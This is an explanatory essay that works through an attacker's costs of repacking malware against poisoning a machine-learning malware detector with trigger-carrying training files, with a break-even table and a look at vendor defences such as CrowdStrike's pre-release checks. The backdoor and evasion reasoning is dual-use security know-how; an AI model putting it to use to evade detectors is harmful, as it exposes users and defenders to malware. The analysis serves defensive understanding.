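Suppose an attacker wants one program to evade one company's malware detector for a week. The attacker can repack the program or try to plant a backdoor in the detector, which the company retrains every quarter. The costs and probabilities in this comparison are illustrative.

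Making and testing a repacked version takes two hours, and 30% of versions go undetected for a week. The attacker keeps trying until one does, so the average cost is

2 / 0.3 = 6.7 hours

Preparing and uploading enough harmless programs with a trigger takes 200 hours. There is a 20% chance that enough of them enter the training set and that the finished model then accepts malware with the same trigger. If the attacker repeats the work after every failure, the average cost is

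200 / 0.2 = 1,000 hours

This is 150 times the cost of repacking, and the attacker also has to wait. The next retraining is 6.5 weeks away on average, and success takes five attempts on average, so the expected delay is

6.5 + 4 × 13 = 58.5 weeks

The choice between poisoning and repacking does not depend much on the exact numbers. Even if poisoning always worked the first time, it would take 200 hours. Repacking would take 1,000 hours only if just one version in 500 lasted the week. Daily retraining would shorten the attacker's wait, but it would also give the company more opportunities to remove the planted files.

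### Goals that favour poisoning

Poisoning becomes more attractive as the attacker's goal grows, because one backdoor can protect every program that carries the trigger. If adding the trigger takes almost no time, what matters is the number of program-weeks, meaning programs multiplied by the weeks each must go undetected. With the same illustrative numbers, repacking costs 6.7 hours per program-week, so poisoning is cheaper above

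1,000 / (2 / 0.3) = 150 program-weeks

| Goal | Program-weeks | Repacking | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program for a week | 1 | 6.7 hours | 1,000 hours |
| One program for a quarter | 13 | 87 hours | 1,000 hours |
| One program for 18 months | 78 | 520 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Twenty new programs a week for a quarter, each needing one week | 260 | 1,733 hours | 1,000 hours |
| The same, but the company finds the trigger after four weeks | 80 | 533 hours | 1,000 hours |

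Even if its effect lasts, poisoning would save the attacker time only if one program stayed hidden for almost three years, and 18 months is the longest that BlackBerry reports for a model without an update. If the chance of success were 40% instead of 20%, poisoning would take 500 hours and would save a little time over those 18 months. Poisoning would also have an advantage if the attacker could not return to replace a detected program, for example on a computer that is rarely online.

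Protecting many future files is a stronger reason to use poisoning. Someone who sells evasion to other criminals might need twenty new programs a week, and poisoning would then save more than 700 hours a quarter. But wide use gives analysts more chances to notice what the programs have in common, and every customer loses protection once analysts notice. Automation also favours repacking. If a tool reduced the work on each version from two hours to ten minutes, poisoning would save time only above 1,800 program-weeks.

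If an attacker wants to harm a rival, repacking their own files won't help, because it cannot make a product flag someone else's program. Poisoning can, but manipulating antivirus verdicts may be quicker because false verdicts can spread without retraining.

Vendors also look for this kind of error. Before CrowdStrike releases a model, it runs the model on stored features of all files found on a significant number of devices. It then corrects wrong detections and adds those files to the next training set. This check would probably protect a popular program, but a small company's product might be on too few devices to be included.

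CrowdStrike has since developed a training method that makes a new model less likely to flag harmless files that the old one accepted. In a 2025 post, CrowdStrike reports that the method reduced these errors from 32 to 26 in one experiment and from 59 to 53 in another. This helps against accidental false alarms but would probably not stop a deliberate attack. Small developers can get more direct help from a service described in VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners*. Developers whose identity VirusTotal has verified can upload their clean software for regular scans, and if an antivirus company's engine flags a file, that company receives the file and its owner's details.

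A false detection may also be short-lived. CrowdStrike can correct one from the cloud without waiting for a new model, so an attacker might spend 1,000 hours to block a rival's program for an afternoon. Computers that rarely connect could keep blocking the program until their next update.
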